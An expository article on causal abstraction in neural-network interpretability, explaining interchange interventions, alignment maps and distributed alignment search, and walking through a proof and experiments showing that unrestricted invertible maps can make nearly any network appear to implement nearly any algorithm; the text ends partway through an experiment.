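# Trivial causal abstraction: when an unrestricted map lets any network implement any algorithm

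## Causal abstraction and the map it depends on

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of a complicated system describes how the system works, not just what it produces. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and epidemics. In artificial intelligence, it is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as the theoretical foundation for that field.

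Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if its internal states can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching part of the network affects the network's output. The matching is a mathematical function that researchers must choose or train. How flexible this function should be is now disputed, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function is allowed, nearly every network passes the test for nearly every algorithm.

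### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another list, and so on until the last layer yields a probability for each possible output:

$$h_1 = f_0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad p(y \mid x) = f_L(h_L).$$

Each list $h_\ell$ is a hidden state, and a single entry in it is the activation of one neuron. Since every layer depends only on the one before, whoever overwrites the whole of $h_\ell$ halfway through a run fixes everything that comes after. (Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fit the same scheme, though there "hidden state" often means the vector at one layer and one token position.)

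In this setting, an algorithm is a small causal model, which is a graph of input variables, intermediate variables and an output. Arrows show which variables feed into which, and each node has a rule that computes its value from its parents' values. The intermediate variables are called high-level variables. Running the algorithm means computing the value of each node in order. An intervention sets a node to a chosen value, ignoring its rule, and then computes the rest as usual.

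The standard toy example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does:

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

The obvious algorithm computes two high-level variables, $v_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $v_2$ (whether the second pair matches), and then checks whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues work through a version with triangles, squares and pentagons as the objects. One of their examples follows.

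| Run | Input | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with $v_2$ from the source | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | True (copied) | True |

The last row shows an interchange intervention. We run the algorithm on the source input, copy the resulting value of $v_2$ into the run on the base input, and recompute the output, which changes from False to True. Both inputs give False on their own, so copying the source's final answer would not produce this result.

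Interventions matter here because many algorithms give the same answers, so accuracy alone can't show which one a network implements. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compared the two-equality algorithm with rivals that also solve the task perfectly. One rival stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the final step. Its output can differ from that of the two-equality algorithm only under intervention. For example, with the base from the table and the source (square, square, triangle, triangle), copying $v_1$ leaves the output False, because the first pair matches in both inputs. Copying the stored first object puts a square next to the base's pentagon, so neither pair matches and the output becomes True.

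The same operation works on a network. We run the network on the base and on the source, replace part of the hidden state in the base run with the same part from the source run, and then run the remaining layers. Interpretability researchers usually call this activation patching, although some also use that name for other edits, such as setting activations to zero. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output for every pair of base and source.

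For the shapes, Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that this would hold. Two input neurons encode each shape. Four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer map to $v_1$, the other four map to $v_2$, and the later hidden neurons map to neither. Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both variables from two separate sources. The network matches the algorithm on all of them.

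### The alignment map

That network passes because its designers put the two equalities into separate groups of neurons. Training gives no such guarantee, and a smaller example from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how a search among neurons can go wrong. The task is logical conjunction: two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that should be True only when both are 1. The hidden layer has two neurons, $a$ and $b$, which hold the inputs after a turn through 20 degrees:

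$$a = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad b = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The network outputs True when $a + b$ exceeds 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right.

Suppose a researcher guesses that $a$ carries the first input and $b$ the second. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source be (1, 1). In the algorithm, copying the first variable from the source gives "True and True", so the output should be True. In the network, the base's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is (0.60, 1.28). Copying $a$ yields (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs False, so the hypothesis fails.

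The swap works if the researcher first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating the result forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum, 1.88, is above the threshold, so the network correctly outputs True. The output is also correct for every other pair. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the coordinates in which the researcher made the swap.

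The turn is an instance of an alignment map: an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, the latent coordinates. Along with $\phi$ the researcher chooses a division of the latent coordinates into blocks, one block for each high-level variable and one for whatever is left over. To copy a variable with block $B$ from source to base, one applies $\phi$ to both hidden states, takes block $B$ from the source and everything else from the base, applies the inverse of $\phi$, and runs the remaining layers from the result:

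$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{B},\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Because $\phi$ is invertible, it discards nothing, so swapping a block with itself returns the original hidden state and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Invertibility also ensures that every edited set of latent coordinates corresponds to exactly one hidden state, from which the network can continue its computation.

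The class of functions that $\phi$ comes from determines what it can rearrange. The identity map, $\phi(h) = h$, rearranges nothing, so each block is a set of neurons, as in the handcrafted network. Anyone who uses this map assumes that neurons are the natural units in which a network stores information.

A rotation, $\phi(h) = Qh$ with $Q$ an orthogonal matrix, allows a block to be any subspace of the hidden state, provided that the subspaces for different variables stand at right angles. (Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but this adds nothing to what a swap can do.) A general invertible linear map, $\phi(h) = Ah$, drops the right angles, so that the directions for two variables may be skewed towards each other. With any linear map, rotations included, the swap reduces to

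$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P$ is a matrix that projects onto the variable's subspace. One fixed $P$ has to serve for every pair of inputs.

An arbitrary invertible map doesn't have this constraint. It can stretch one region of the space and bend another, and the edit it makes can depend in a complicated way on which two hidden states are involved. Sutter and colleagues require only a one-to-one correspondence between hidden states and latent coordinates at each layer. Taken literally, this allows discontinuous maps, which could send two nearly identical hidden states to opposite ends of the latent space.

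Most work in the field has used rotations and assumed the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features in directions or linear subspaces of their hidden states. Geiger and colleagues reason that if the hypothesis is correct, rotations should be enough for interpretability. If it is false for some feature, a search confined to rotations may miss a variable that the network encodes in another form.

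### Finding the map by training

One can read the right angle off the weights in the conjunction example, but nobody can do this with sixteen neurons, let alone several hundred. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the rotation by gradient descent instead.

The researcher first picks a layer and decides how many latent coordinates each high-level variable gets. This block size and the network's weights stay fixed throughout the search; only $Q$ changes. Each training example has a base input, one or more high-level variables to swap, and a source input for each of those variables. The label is the counterfactual answer that the algorithm produces on the base input when the chosen variables take their values from the source inputs.

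Then the network goes through the parallel procedure. It processes the base and the sources up to the chosen layer, $Q$ rotates the hidden states, the blocks change places, the inverse of $Q$ rotates the result back, and the remaining layers turn it into a probability for each output. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the algorithm's counterfactual answer, summed over the training examples:

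$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{n} \log p_\phi\big(y_n \mid b_n, s_n\big).$$

Here $b_n$ is the base, $s_n$ is the source or sources, and $y_n$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap. Gradient descent carries the error back through the upper layers and adjusts $Q$ to reduce it.

The loss depends only on the network's final output. DAS never checks directly whether the block for $v_1$ takes different sets of values depending on whether the first pair matches. Sutter and colleagues point out that users of the method treat a low loss as sufficient evidence that such a correspondence exists. The labels come from the algorithm under test, so training pushes $\phi$ towards whatever makes the network imitate that algorithm. A more flexible map leaves more room for this than a rotation, which leaves fairly little.

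After training, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's most probable output equals the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{y}\, p_\phi(y \mid b_n, s_n) = y_n\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 0.5. A score of 1 on all possible interventions would mean a perfect abstraction, and any lower score counts as an approximate one.

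Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality perfectly, with random vectors in place of shapes. In the first layer of a network with sixteen neurons per layer, the best rotation for the two-equality algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60 in that layer, and the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The brute-force search probably scored lower than that map because it only tried sliding windows of neighbouring neurons. These figures are the best of three runs, and those for the rotations come from the training data, so they don't show how well the fit would carry over to new inputs.

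In the same experiment, with the same block size, the two-equality algorithm's score fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The rival algorithm that stores the first object never scored above 0.55 in any layer. These scores were informative because they singled out one algorithm at one place in the network and could have come out differently.

Even a perfect score may not show what a block contains. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues analysed BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a block with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second", as *dog* entails *mammal*. They then trained a second rotation inside that block, which split it into parts that carried the identities of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the block held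 the two words rather than their relation. When they applied the same method to the equality network, looking for the first object inside the block for $v_1$, the IIA was 0.51, about chance. They concluded that this network does represent sameness itself.

### Which interventions researchers test

A hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so researchers could in principle set a block to any values, but in practice they test only values that some input produces. Geiger and colleagues interpret only those values. To interpret a setting of the four neurons for $v_1$, they find an input that produces it, run the algorithm on that input, and read off $v_1$. If two inputs produced the same setting but different values of $v_1$, the setting would have no consistent interpretation, and the claim of abstraction would fail.

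Sutter and colleagues call such interventions input-restricted. Their definition also includes chains, where the copied value comes from a run that already contained a swap.

The restriction is meant to exclude evidence from steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding an arbitrary vector to a hidden state. Steering often works, sometimes through a component that has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on that component does nothing, because it swaps in the value already there. Geiger and colleagues hold that this kind of steering shows how one might control a network but does not uncover how the network reasons.

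But the restriction applies to the values that go into a swap, not to the hidden state that results. Combining one block from the source with the rest from the base may give a hidden state that no input ever produces, and the resulting state depends on $\phi$. For the same base and source, the identity map, a rotation and a non-linear map can give three different hidden states, from which the upper layers may compute three different outputs.

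The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these maps over another. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues noted that their method would be well defined for any invertible and differentiable function, adding only that an efficient implementation would be harder. In the later theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues declined to assume the linear representation hypothesis because it might rule out meaningful structure, and left it to experiment to decide whether a particular way of dividing up a network is useful. Sutter and colleagues also observe that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. The restriction to rotations is a convention based on a hypothesis, and the definition alone permits any invertible map. This raises the question of what a perfect score reveals about the network if every such map is allowed.

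## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

It reveals very little. Sutter and colleagues proved, as the first theorem of their paper, that when a network and an algorithm meet five assumptions, some invertible alignment map makes the two agree on every input-restricted intervention. The network need not use anything that resembles the algorithm's high-level variables. The assumptions are these:

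1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer (injectivity).
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some hidden state makes the remaining layers give that output, without a tie for first place (reachability).
4. The network is wide and deep enough. Each high-level variable can have a neuron to itself, a variable that depends on another can have one in a later layer, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
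5. The network gives the right answer to the task on every input.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network. The network and the algorithm are both right on every input, so their outputs already match without interventions. The theorem is about rival explanations of the same behaviour, such as the two-equality algorithm and the one that stores the first object. It does not cover a network that adds and an algorithm that multiplies.

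### A lookup table for two bits

A small case contains nearly the whole idea. The task is exclusive or (XOR): the input is two bits, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The algorithm under test has one high-level variable, which copies the first bit:

$$v = x_1, \qquad y = v \text{ XOR } x_2.$$

Suppose the network's last hidden layer has two neurons, $a$ and $b$. Earlier layers have already computed the answer and stored it in $a$, while $b$ holds the first bit. The final layer outputs 1 if $a$ exceeds 0.5 and ignores $b$. So from this layer on, the network reads off the finished answer without combining the first bit with the second.

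No linear alignment map can make every swap match the algorithm. With a linear map, a swap adds $P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ to the base's hidden state, so equal differences have equal effects. For base 00 and source 11, the hidden states are (0, 0) and (0, 1). The algorithm's answer goes from 0 to 1 when $v$ comes from the source, so the difference (0, 1) has to raise $a$ by more than 0.5. For base 01 and source 10, the hidden states are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The difference is again (0, 1), but the answer has to go from 1 to 0, so $P$ would also have to lower $a$ by at least 0.5, which contradicts the first case.

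An unrestricted map gets round the problem by giving each input a code:

| Input | Hidden state $(a, b)$ | Latent coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 11 | (0, 1) | (4, 4) |

The first latent coordinate is the block for $v$, and the second is left over. Either coordinate alone identifies the input. Copying the first coordinate from input $j$ into a run on input $i$ gives the point $(j, i)$. If $j$ and $i$ are the same input, the copy changes nothing. No input produces the twelve points where $j$ and $i$ differ, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which hidden states they should correspond to.

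The researcher can therefore choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends the twelve new points, six of which need the output 1 and six the output 0. Let it send the six that need 1 to the hidden states (5, 1) through (5, 6), where $a$ is far above the threshold, and the six that need 0 to (−5, 1) through (−5, 6), where $a$ is far below it. No input produces any of these twelve hidden states.

With base 00 and source 10, for example, the codes are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the swap gives (3, 1). The 3 identifies the source as 10, so $v$ is 1. The 1 identifies the base as 00, so $x_2$ is 0. The algorithm's answer is 1, so $\phi^{-1}$ maps (3, 1) to one of the hidden states with $a = 5$, and the network outputs 1. The outputs for the other fifteen pairs also match the algorithm, so the IIA is 1.00.

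Now consider a rival algorithm in which the high-level variable is the second bit:

$$v = x_2, \qquad y = x_1 \text{ XOR } v.$$

The rival algorithm fits just as well as the original. The next table gives the output each one requires for every swap, with the original first.

| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 01 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
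| 10 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 11 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The entries on the diagonal are the network's own answers, and they are the same for both algorithms. Of the twelve other entries, eight differ. To fit the rival, the researcher leaves the network and the four codes alone and sends those eight points to hidden states on the other side of the threshold. The IIA is again 1.00. (Linear maps fail for the rival too, on the same two pairs as before.)

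So the map is a lookup table, and the algorithm's answers are stored in $\phi^{-1}$. The network only has to keep the four inputs distinct and have hidden states that lead to each output. Almost any network that solves XOR meets these conditions, and meeting them is not evidence of which bit, if either, the network uses as an intermediate variable.

An alignment map has to cover the whole plane, not just sixteen points. Sutter and colleagues leave every other hidden state where it is unless one of the codes already occupies that spot. For instance, the hidden state (2, 2) cannot keep its coordinates because they belong to input 01, so it is mapped to (1, 0), which input 01's own hidden state vacated. Any other one-to-one matching of the leftover points would also work.

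### The general construction

For a larger network, Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time. They assign each high-level variable a single latent coordinate in some layer, placing no variable before one it depends on. A layer without variables gets the identity map.

At a layer that does hold variables, they begin with all the hidden states that can arrive there before any swap at that layer, including those that result from swaps further down. There are only countably many, because the inputs are countable and input-restricted interventions copy only values that come from runs on inputs. The map gives these states codes that differ in every coordinate:

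$$h \neq h' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(h)_i \neq \phi(h')_i \quad \text{for every coordinate } i.$$

This is possible because the real numbers are uncountable, so each coordinate has more than enough values to give every hidden state its own. A single coordinate then identifies the hidden state, and by injectivity the hidden state identifies the input and the relevant results of any earlier swaps. Anyone who knows the encoding could read the coordinate for $v$, find the corresponding input, run the algorithm on it, and report the value of $v$. The formal definition of abstraction requires exactly such a rule from coordinates to values, and it allows the coordinate to carry all the other information about the input too.

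A swap at this layer mixes coordinates from different runs. Each swapped coordinate identifies its source, and the spare coordinate, which no swap touches, still identifies the base. Every layer needs a spare neuron because the algorithm may still need the base's inputs, and these would be lost if a swap could replace all the coordinates at once. With the spare coordinate, the mixed code determines the value of every variable so far and hence the answer that the algorithm would give.

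Each mixed code still needs a hidden state. By the reachability assumption, at least one hidden state at this layer leads to the required answer without a tie. Because networks are continuous functions, every hidden state in a small enough ball around it leads to the same answer. The ball contains uncountably many hidden states, while there are only countably many mixed codes and hidden states already in use, so each mixed code can have its own unused hidden state that yields the right output.

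The table grows quickly because $n$ inputs and $k$ variables in one layer give $n^{k+1}$ possible codes. The network's ordinary runs determine only $n$ of them. For hierarchical equality with shapes, these runs determine 81 of the 531,441 codes, and whoever builds the map chooses the other 531,360 to suit the algorithm.

Induction extends the argument to all layers. Sutter and colleagues show that three facts carry over from each layer to the next: the coordinate for a variable determines its value, the spare coordinates preserve the values of all earlier variables, and the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer whatever swaps have been made so far. All three hold at the input layer because the network solves the task. At the end of the network, the third fact means that IIA is perfect.

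When the variables occupy several layers, the induction also needs each layer to map distinct edited hidden states from below to distinct outputs. No input produces those edited states, so injectivity on inputs does not by itself guarantee this. Sutter and colleagues derive both properties from the same assumption, which therefore has to cover more than the wording in their main text suggests. Because the hidden states for the mixed codes can be chosen freely, it should usually be possible to avoid collisions. The problem does not arise if all the variables sit in one layer, as the two equalities do.

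### Whether different inputs give different hidden states

The theorem would have little practical relevance if its assumptions were unrealistic. Injectivity looks the most doubtful of the five because parts of a neural network discard information. The common activation function ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so two inputs that give every neuron in a layer a negative value produce identical activations from that layer on.

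Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost never maps two different inputs to the same hidden states. Each transformer block adds a vector to the hidden state it receives. Suppose two hidden states differ before the block. If the block adds the same vector to both, they still differ. If it adds different vectors, the results could coincide only if one particular weight had exactly the value that cancels the difference, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of taking any given value. Because there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that this happens for at least one pair is also zero. The result applies to the hidden states of all token positions in a layer taken together, and only to untrained networks.

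In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extend injectivity to trained models and to the hidden state at the last token alone. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore give different prompts different states with probability one.

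Training could steer the weights into the thin set where collisions occur. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by observing that one step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights and is locally invertible outside a set of volume zero. A step can therefore stretch and bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it to zero volume. After any finite number of steps, different prompts still have different last-token states with probability one. The proof assumes a finite maximum prompt length, step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues requires different prompts to have different hidden states at earlier layers. This follows from the same result, because two prompts that shared all their hidden states at some layer would also share the final last-token state.

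The same group searched for collisions in several language models and found none in about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts. In that search, the smallest distance between states for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. For two of the models, they then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

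These proofs are about real numbers, whereas computers round. Simple counting shows that rounding must cause collisions somewhere. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each token's hidden state. At 16 bits per number, that allows at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states. With a vocabulary of some 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than that, and the model accepts much longer ones. Some prompts must share a last-token state exactly. (The hidden states of all positions together escape this argument, because longer prompts have more of them.)

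*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) theoretically analyzes pairs of long prompts that are identical except that one repeats the last token. As the prompts get longer, their last-token states move closer together until floating-point numbers can no longer distinguish them, and measurements on Gemma 7B showed this effect. So on actual hardware, injectivity at the last token fails for some inputs that the model accepts.

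I don't think this rescues causal abstraction, because nobody tests all possible prompts.

Collisions are hard to find in a test set, which has perhaps a million inputs. Sutter and colleagues ran their hierarchical-equality network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two identical hidden states, even though their proof of injectivity does not cover that kind of network. Rounding does limit the code, since a single 32-bit number has only about 4 billion values, too few to give every sentence its own label. But researchers usually give a variable a block of several coordinates, which raises the limit enormously.

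### The other assumptions

A network that solves the task already mostly satisfies the reachability assumption. If the network correctly answers True on some input, its hidden states on that input lead to True from every layer. The assumption adds a requirement only for answers that the algorithm gives under intervention but never otherwise. Consider the task of doubling a bit, and an algorithm that makes two copies of the bit and adds them. Its ordinary answers are 0 and 2, but if one copy comes from a different input, the answer is 1. The network must then have some hidden state that leads to 1, although it never gives that answer without intervention.

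Such a hidden state may not exist. The final layer of a language model turns a few thousand numbers into scores for a vocabulary that is often far larger, and this mismatch, known as the softmax bottleneck, can make some tokens impossible to select. For example, suppose the hidden state is one number $h$ and three tokens have the scores $-h$, 0 and $h$. The second token never has the highest score on its own, because all three tie at $h = 0$ and one of the others scores higher everywhere else. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for such tokens and found them in 13, where the affected tokens were very infrequent. The bottleneck hardly matters for tasks with answers like True and False.

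The usual transformer design normalises the input to each component and then adds the original input back to the result. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that any continuous function wrapped in this way can produce every possible output vector. Earlier layers therefore add no limits of their own in a standard transformer, and an edit at one of them can produce any answer that the last layer can give. Attention alone lacks this property in general, as do plain two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU.

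Text inputs are countable, since there are finitely many strings of each length, and so are digital images, since each pixel has finitely many values. The inputs to the hierarchical-equality network are vectors of real numbers, which are uncountable in theory, though a computer can represent only finitely many such vectors.

The network needs only modest width and depth. Two equalities in one layer need three neurons, including the spare one. A chain of ten variables, each computed from the one before, needs ten layers. Sutter and colleagues expect large networks to meet these requirements for most reasonable algorithms, and this seems right for the small algorithms that researchers test.

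### Existence without learnability

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it is continuous, and the codes can scatter neighbouring hidden states across the latent space. For a finite set of inputs, a map would still exist even if it had to be continuous. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. The sixteen assignments in the XOR example are such a list, so a smooth map could make them all. Requiring continuity would matter only if there were also a limit on how sharply the map may bend.

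The theorem also does not imply that training would find the map. Writing down the table requires knowing the hidden state for every input, the algorithm's answer to every swap, and which hidden states lead to which outputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. Even when a hidden state determines the input, working out which input it was can still be hard. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) assumes injectivity and treats computing the inverse efficiently as the whole difficulty.

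Distances between hidden states give some idea of how hard the map can be to fit. In the last hidden layer of the hierarchical-equality network, Sutter and colleagues found that the closest pairs of inputs with the same values for both equalities were about 0.0003 apart. The closest pairs that differed in at least one equality were about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. The network keeps all inputs distinct, but it nearly merges those that the two-equality algorithm treats alike. Language models also have near-collisions. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the hidden states for certain easily confused words stay close together until the last few layers when the rest of the sentence is the same.

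A map for the algorithm that stores the first object has to magnify those tiny gaps, because it must recover the object and not just whether it matches its neighbour. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible non-linear map for this algorithm, it fitted 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 0.99. With 1,280,000 examples, its IIA did not exceed 0.55, even though they scored it on its training data. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to represent the function in the proof.

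A map fitted to some inputs does not determine how to map the rest. If someone adds a fifth input to a finished table of four, the old entries do not determine where its swaps should go. The theorem avoids this problem only by building every possible input into the map from the start. It is therefore compatible with the view that failure on new inputs distinguishes spurious maps from genuine ones. If that view is right, generalisation could be a remedy.

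Finally, the theorem does not apply to networks that fail at the task. When base and source are the same input, no alignment map can correct the network's own mistakes. But most tests pair different inputs, and for those pairs the construction doesn't require the network to be right. For example, a network could get all four XOR inputs wrong but still have hidden states that produce each output. The twelve off-diagonal entries would be as free as before, so a suitable map would score 0.75 on all sixteen pairs and 1.00 on the twelve with different inputs. This shows only that such maps exist. The evidence that gradient descent can find them for untrained and unsuccessful networks is experimental.

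## Experiments with increasingly expressive maps

Sutter and colleagues provide that evidence in the second half of their paper. They froze the weights of several networks, trained increasingly flexible alignment maps on them, and measured the IIA for different algorithms. Some of these networks had random weights, and others had finished training but still failed at the task. Neither kind of network can implement an algorithm that solves the task, so a high score must come from the map.

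### The maps

The simplest map was the identity. It has nothing to train, so the researchers searched directly for the neurons to put in each variable's block. Each block started empty, and they repeatedly added the neuron that lowered the loss most. The next map was an orthogonal matrix trained by gradient descent, as in DAS.

For the non-linear map they used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a design that Gomez and colleagues published in 2017 to save memory during training. An ordinary neural network would not do, because it usually has no inverse. A RevNet layer avoids the problem by splitting the hidden state into two halves, $u$ and $w$, and changing one half at a time:

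$$u' = u + F(w), \qquad w' = w + G(u').$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks, and neither has to be invertible. Given $u'$ and $w'$, we can recover $w$ by subtracting $G(u')$ from $w'$, then recover $u$ by subtracting $F(w)$ from $u'$. The map becomes more expressive with more layers (depth) or more hidden neurons inside $F$ and $G$ (width).

Even a single layer can hold the kind of lookup table on which the existence proof relies. Take the XOR network again, where $a$ holds the answer, $b$ holds the first bit, and no linear map works. Let $u = a$ and $w = b$, with $F(0) = 0$ and $F(1) = 2$. Then $u'$ has a different value for each input, so $G$ can give $w'$ any four values, for example these:

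| Input | $(a, b)$ | $u'$ | $w'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 3 | 30 |
| 11 | (0, 1) | 2 | 70 |

Let $w'$ be the block for the high-level variable. A swap combines the source's $w'$ with the base's $u'$, and the inverse then computes $w' - G(u')$. In an ordinary run the result is 0 or 1. The twelve swaps between different inputs give twelve other distinct numbers, and $F$ can take any value at each of them. For instance, with base 00 and source 10, $G(0)$ is 0 and the result is 30. The output should be 1 under the algorithm that copies the first bit, so we set $F(30)$ to −5, which makes $a$ equal to 5, far above the threshold. Choosing $F$ in the same way for the other eleven swaps brings the IIA to 1.00, and a different set of twelve values would do the same for the rival algorithm that copies the second bit. $F$ only has to fit fourteen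 points, and extra width lets it do so.

### Hierarchical equality

The first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and took four objects as input, each a vector of four numbers. After training on about a million examples, it was right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested it against the algorithm that computes both equalities, the algorithm that copies the first object, and an intermediate one that computes only the left equality as a separate step. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

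The RevNet in the main comparison had ten layers of width 16. If $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer, this comes to about 5,100 weights. The network under study has about 800, and a rotation of one of its layers has 120 free parameters. So the non-linear map had more than enough capacity to learn the task by itself. It also trained on more examples than the network did.

The identity map generally scored worst. With rotations, the IIA for both algorithms that use equalities dropped substantially in the third layer. This broadly agrees with the original DAS experiments, although the drop there came earlier, in the second layer. A natural reading is that the network compares the objects early and has merged the comparisons into a single answer by the end.

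With the RevNet, the IIA no longer dropped and was close to 1 in all three layers. The third layer still has different activations for inputs with different equalities, so a flexible enough map can recover the equalities there. But the RevNet scores alone don't distinguish the layer where the network makes the comparison from a layer where information about it merely remains.

These figures are the best of ten runs with different random seeds. Reporting the best run is a fair way to show that training can find a good map, but it gives little information about how often training does.

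The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near chance (50%) with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict with the theorem to the limited capacity of their RevNet. The distances between hidden states suggest that the map's task gets harder from layer to layer, because the network progressively squeezes together the inputs that the map has to separate. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs that differ in an equality are about twice as far apart as the closest pairs that agree on both. This ratio rises to about 19 in the first layer, 27 in the second and 45 in the third.

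The training history fits this explanation. Partway through training, the algorithm that copies the first object did reach some alignment, especially in the third layer, but lost it in the second half of training. An early network would have had less time to bring those inputs close together, though the experiments did not measure distances at that stage.

If the explanation is right, the RevNet's rejection of one of the three algorithms depended on its size, and a larger RevNet trained for longer might have accepted that algorithm too. The rejection would then be only weak evidence in defence of non-linear maps.

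In a further experiment, they varied the size of the map. With a single reversible layer, the IIA for the two-equality algorithm increased with the width of $F$ and $G$ and with the number of latent coordinates in each block. They then applied maps of different sizes to the first layer of the network at successive stages of its training, giving each equality eight of the 16 coordinates. Before training, the most complex map already reached an IIA above 80%. The simpler maps scored lower at first and gradually caught up as the network learned.

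A score of 80% is far above chance for a network that was never trained on the task, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network can reach 100%. Untrained networks were also easier to align in later layers than in earlier ones, perhaps because fewer random layers then lie between the edit and the output.

### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

One difficulty with interpreting these results is that nobody knows for certain which algorithm the trained network uses. Sutter and colleagues dealt with this in a second task, where they could decide the algorithm themselves. The input is three pairs of objects. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for whether the first, second and third pair match. By the distributive law of logic, the correct answer can be written in two ways:

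$$y = (P \land Q) \lor (Q \land R) = Q \land (P \lor R).$$

Each expression corresponds to an algorithm. "And-Or-And" computes $P \land Q$ and $Q \land R$ as its high-level variables and outputs True if either holds. "And-Or" computes $Q$ and $P \lor R$ and outputs True if both hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer in ordinary runs but can differ when a swap changes one of their variables.

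They first trained ordinary networks, with three layers of 24 neurons, on the task alone. When the map was a rotation, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, particularly in the later layers, where And-Or-And fell close to 0.5. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

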